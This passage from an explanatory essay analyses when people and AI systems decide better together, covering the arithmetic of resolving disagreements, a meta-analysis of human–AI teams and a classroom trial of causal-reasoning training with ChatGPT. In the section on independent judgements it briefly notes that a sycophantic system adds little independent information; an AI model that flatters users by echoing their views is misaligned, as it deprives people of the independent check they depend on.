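One advantage of deferring to the person is that they are responsible for the result and can explain the decision to others. Jain and Khurana want explicit rules for when a system may override the person, must defer or should suggest a review afterwards, but leave them to future work. For the subscription company, a reasonable rule would let the person decide and require both parties to record what they expect. If the person pays for couriers and predicts 4%, a rate still at 6% a year later is evidence against their model. This evidence is weaker than a pilot's, because there is no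 comparison group and other things will have changed during the year.

### Whether the two models should match

If the person and the system agreed about everything, they would have no disputes to settle, but the system could never correct the person. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses when a person and an AI system are more accurate together than either is alone, which the paper calls synergy. It describes each case by whether the person's first judgement, the system's judgement and the final decision were each right.

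Suppose the final decision follows the person's and the system's judgements whenever they agree. The pair can then do better than either alone only through the cases where they disagree. It beats the system alone if the person corrects the system's mistakes more often than they overrule its right answers. For the pair to beat the person alone, the same must hold with the roles reversed.

In the earlier example, the system identifies the right cause 80% of the time and the person does so 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Both are right in 56% of cases, and they disagree in 38%. If they resolve a share q of those disagreements correctly, the pair is right in 56% + 38% × q of all cases. To beat the system's 80%, q must be above 63%. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would give 75%, which is less accurate than using the system alone.

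As before, the pair could achieve at most 94%. If their causal models came to have the same flaws, so that the person was wrong whenever the system was, this limit would fall to 80%, and no method of resolving disagreements could improve on the system alone. Making two causal models alike lowers the limit unless it also makes at least one of them more accurate.

Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining judgements considers only each party's overall accuracy. The pair has to judge which of them is more likely to be right in each case. Across seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which a system that is much more accurate than the people using it can make them less likely to correct it. They found that synergy was still possible despite some bias toward accepting the system's answer, if the two parties'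 errors were different enough.

Independence between the person's and the system's answers is easy to lose. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an AI may provide little independent information to begin with. A sycophantic system provides even less. The person and the system should therefore answer separately at first, even if the goal is a single diagram.

Comparing two separate models is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the cost of the work. Suppose the person and the system resolve three-quarters of their disagreements correctly. They are then right in 84.5% of cases, compared with 80% for the system alone. To gain those 4.5 correct decisions per hundred cases, they have to settle 38 disagreements. If settling one costs more than about 12% of what a correct decision is worth, the company should let the system decide. If the person also has to work through every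 case separately, the total cost per case can be at most 4.5% of that value. The joint work may well be too expensive for sorting routine complaints, but probably not for a yearly decision about how to keep customers.

### What happens in human–AI teams

Experiments suggest that most teams don't yet get this benefit. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, based mostly on other kinds of AI, found a loss of 0.23.

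Comparing a team with its better member is a demanding test. Experimenters learn which member was better only from the results, so when the two are close in ability, the luckier one becomes the standard. This may explain part of the loss, though probably not most of it. Results also vary enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

Teams did better by both standards when the person and the AI divided the work. This fits the calculation about coordination effort, because two parties with separate jobs have fewer disagreements to settle. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons are exploratory, since the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

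People also improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, instead compared teams with whichever member did better alone, the person or the AI. Teams tended to beat that member when people received explanations and also learned how their decisions had turned out, and tended to do worse when people received explanations but didn't learn the outcomes. This tentative pattern suggests that testing helps more than argument, since a person who never finds out whether the gift theory was right can't learn when to believe the system's explanations.

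AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those made after full reading. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. Checks this small can miss errors, although the 2024 results point the same way. None of these averages separates causal disagreement from the other reasons a team can do worse than its better member.

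### Training people to reason about causes

If different causal models are useful, it matters whether people who work with AI keep thinking differently from it and from one another. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues tested this in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, published on OpenAI's website in August 2026. They randomly assigned 13 classes, totaling 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan, to four conditions: a short training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), both, or neither.

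The training was a game about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out chains of cause and effect, explain why each link should hold, and say when it wouldn't. The other students played a version without the lessons or feedback. Everyone then wrote about 180 words of advice on how the university's shop could make more alumni aware of its merchandise and get them to buy it. Three trained raters scored each answer from 1 to 5.

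| Condition | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 249 | 2.2 |
| Causal training | 256 | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT | 197 | 3.1 |
| Both | 351 | 3.0 |

ChatGPT raised scores by 0.83 points, but causal training didn't raise them. Training did raise students' scores for stating when a claim would fail, by 0.87 points on a separate five-point scale. ChatGPT alone hardly affected these scores, and the two together raised them by 1.1 points. Training also made students' ideas differ more from their classmates' ideas, by about half a standard deviation. Access to ChatGPT didn't affect this diversity, even among trained students.

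The raters seem to have penalised these differences. Among otherwise similar answers, one whose ideas were a standard deviation further from everyone else's scored about 0.3 points lower. Answers that explained mechanisms or stated when a claim would fail also scored lower. Under the scoring guide, answers earned credit for suggestions such as using several advertising channels and making it easier to buy, so students had little to gain from offering an unusual theory of why alumni don't buy sweatshirts.

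Four of the 12 authors have ties to OpenAI: two work there, one contributed while employed there, and one was a paid contractor. The paper names no funder, and the list of sponsors is hidden in the trial's public registration, Asirvatham's *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025). The registration's first hypothesis was that training and ChatGPT would reinforce each other. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes their effects as complementary. That is a fair description of how students reasoned in writing, but not of their scores, where the combination produced no detectable additional gain.

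The results are probably also less precise than they look. Most conditions had only three classes, and the analysis treated groups of students within a class as independent, although classmates share a teacher and a timetable. GPT-5 scored the students' causal reasoning. The students had just received a reminder to use what the game had taught them, so the effect may fade.

The experiment measured whether students' ideas differed, but not whether their mistakes did. It also didn't compare any student's causal model with ChatGPT's. Nobody carried out the recommendations, so the raters' scores are predictions about what would sell, and the raters may have shared the conventional causal model. The shop would have had to try some of the unusual ideas to find out whether they were better.
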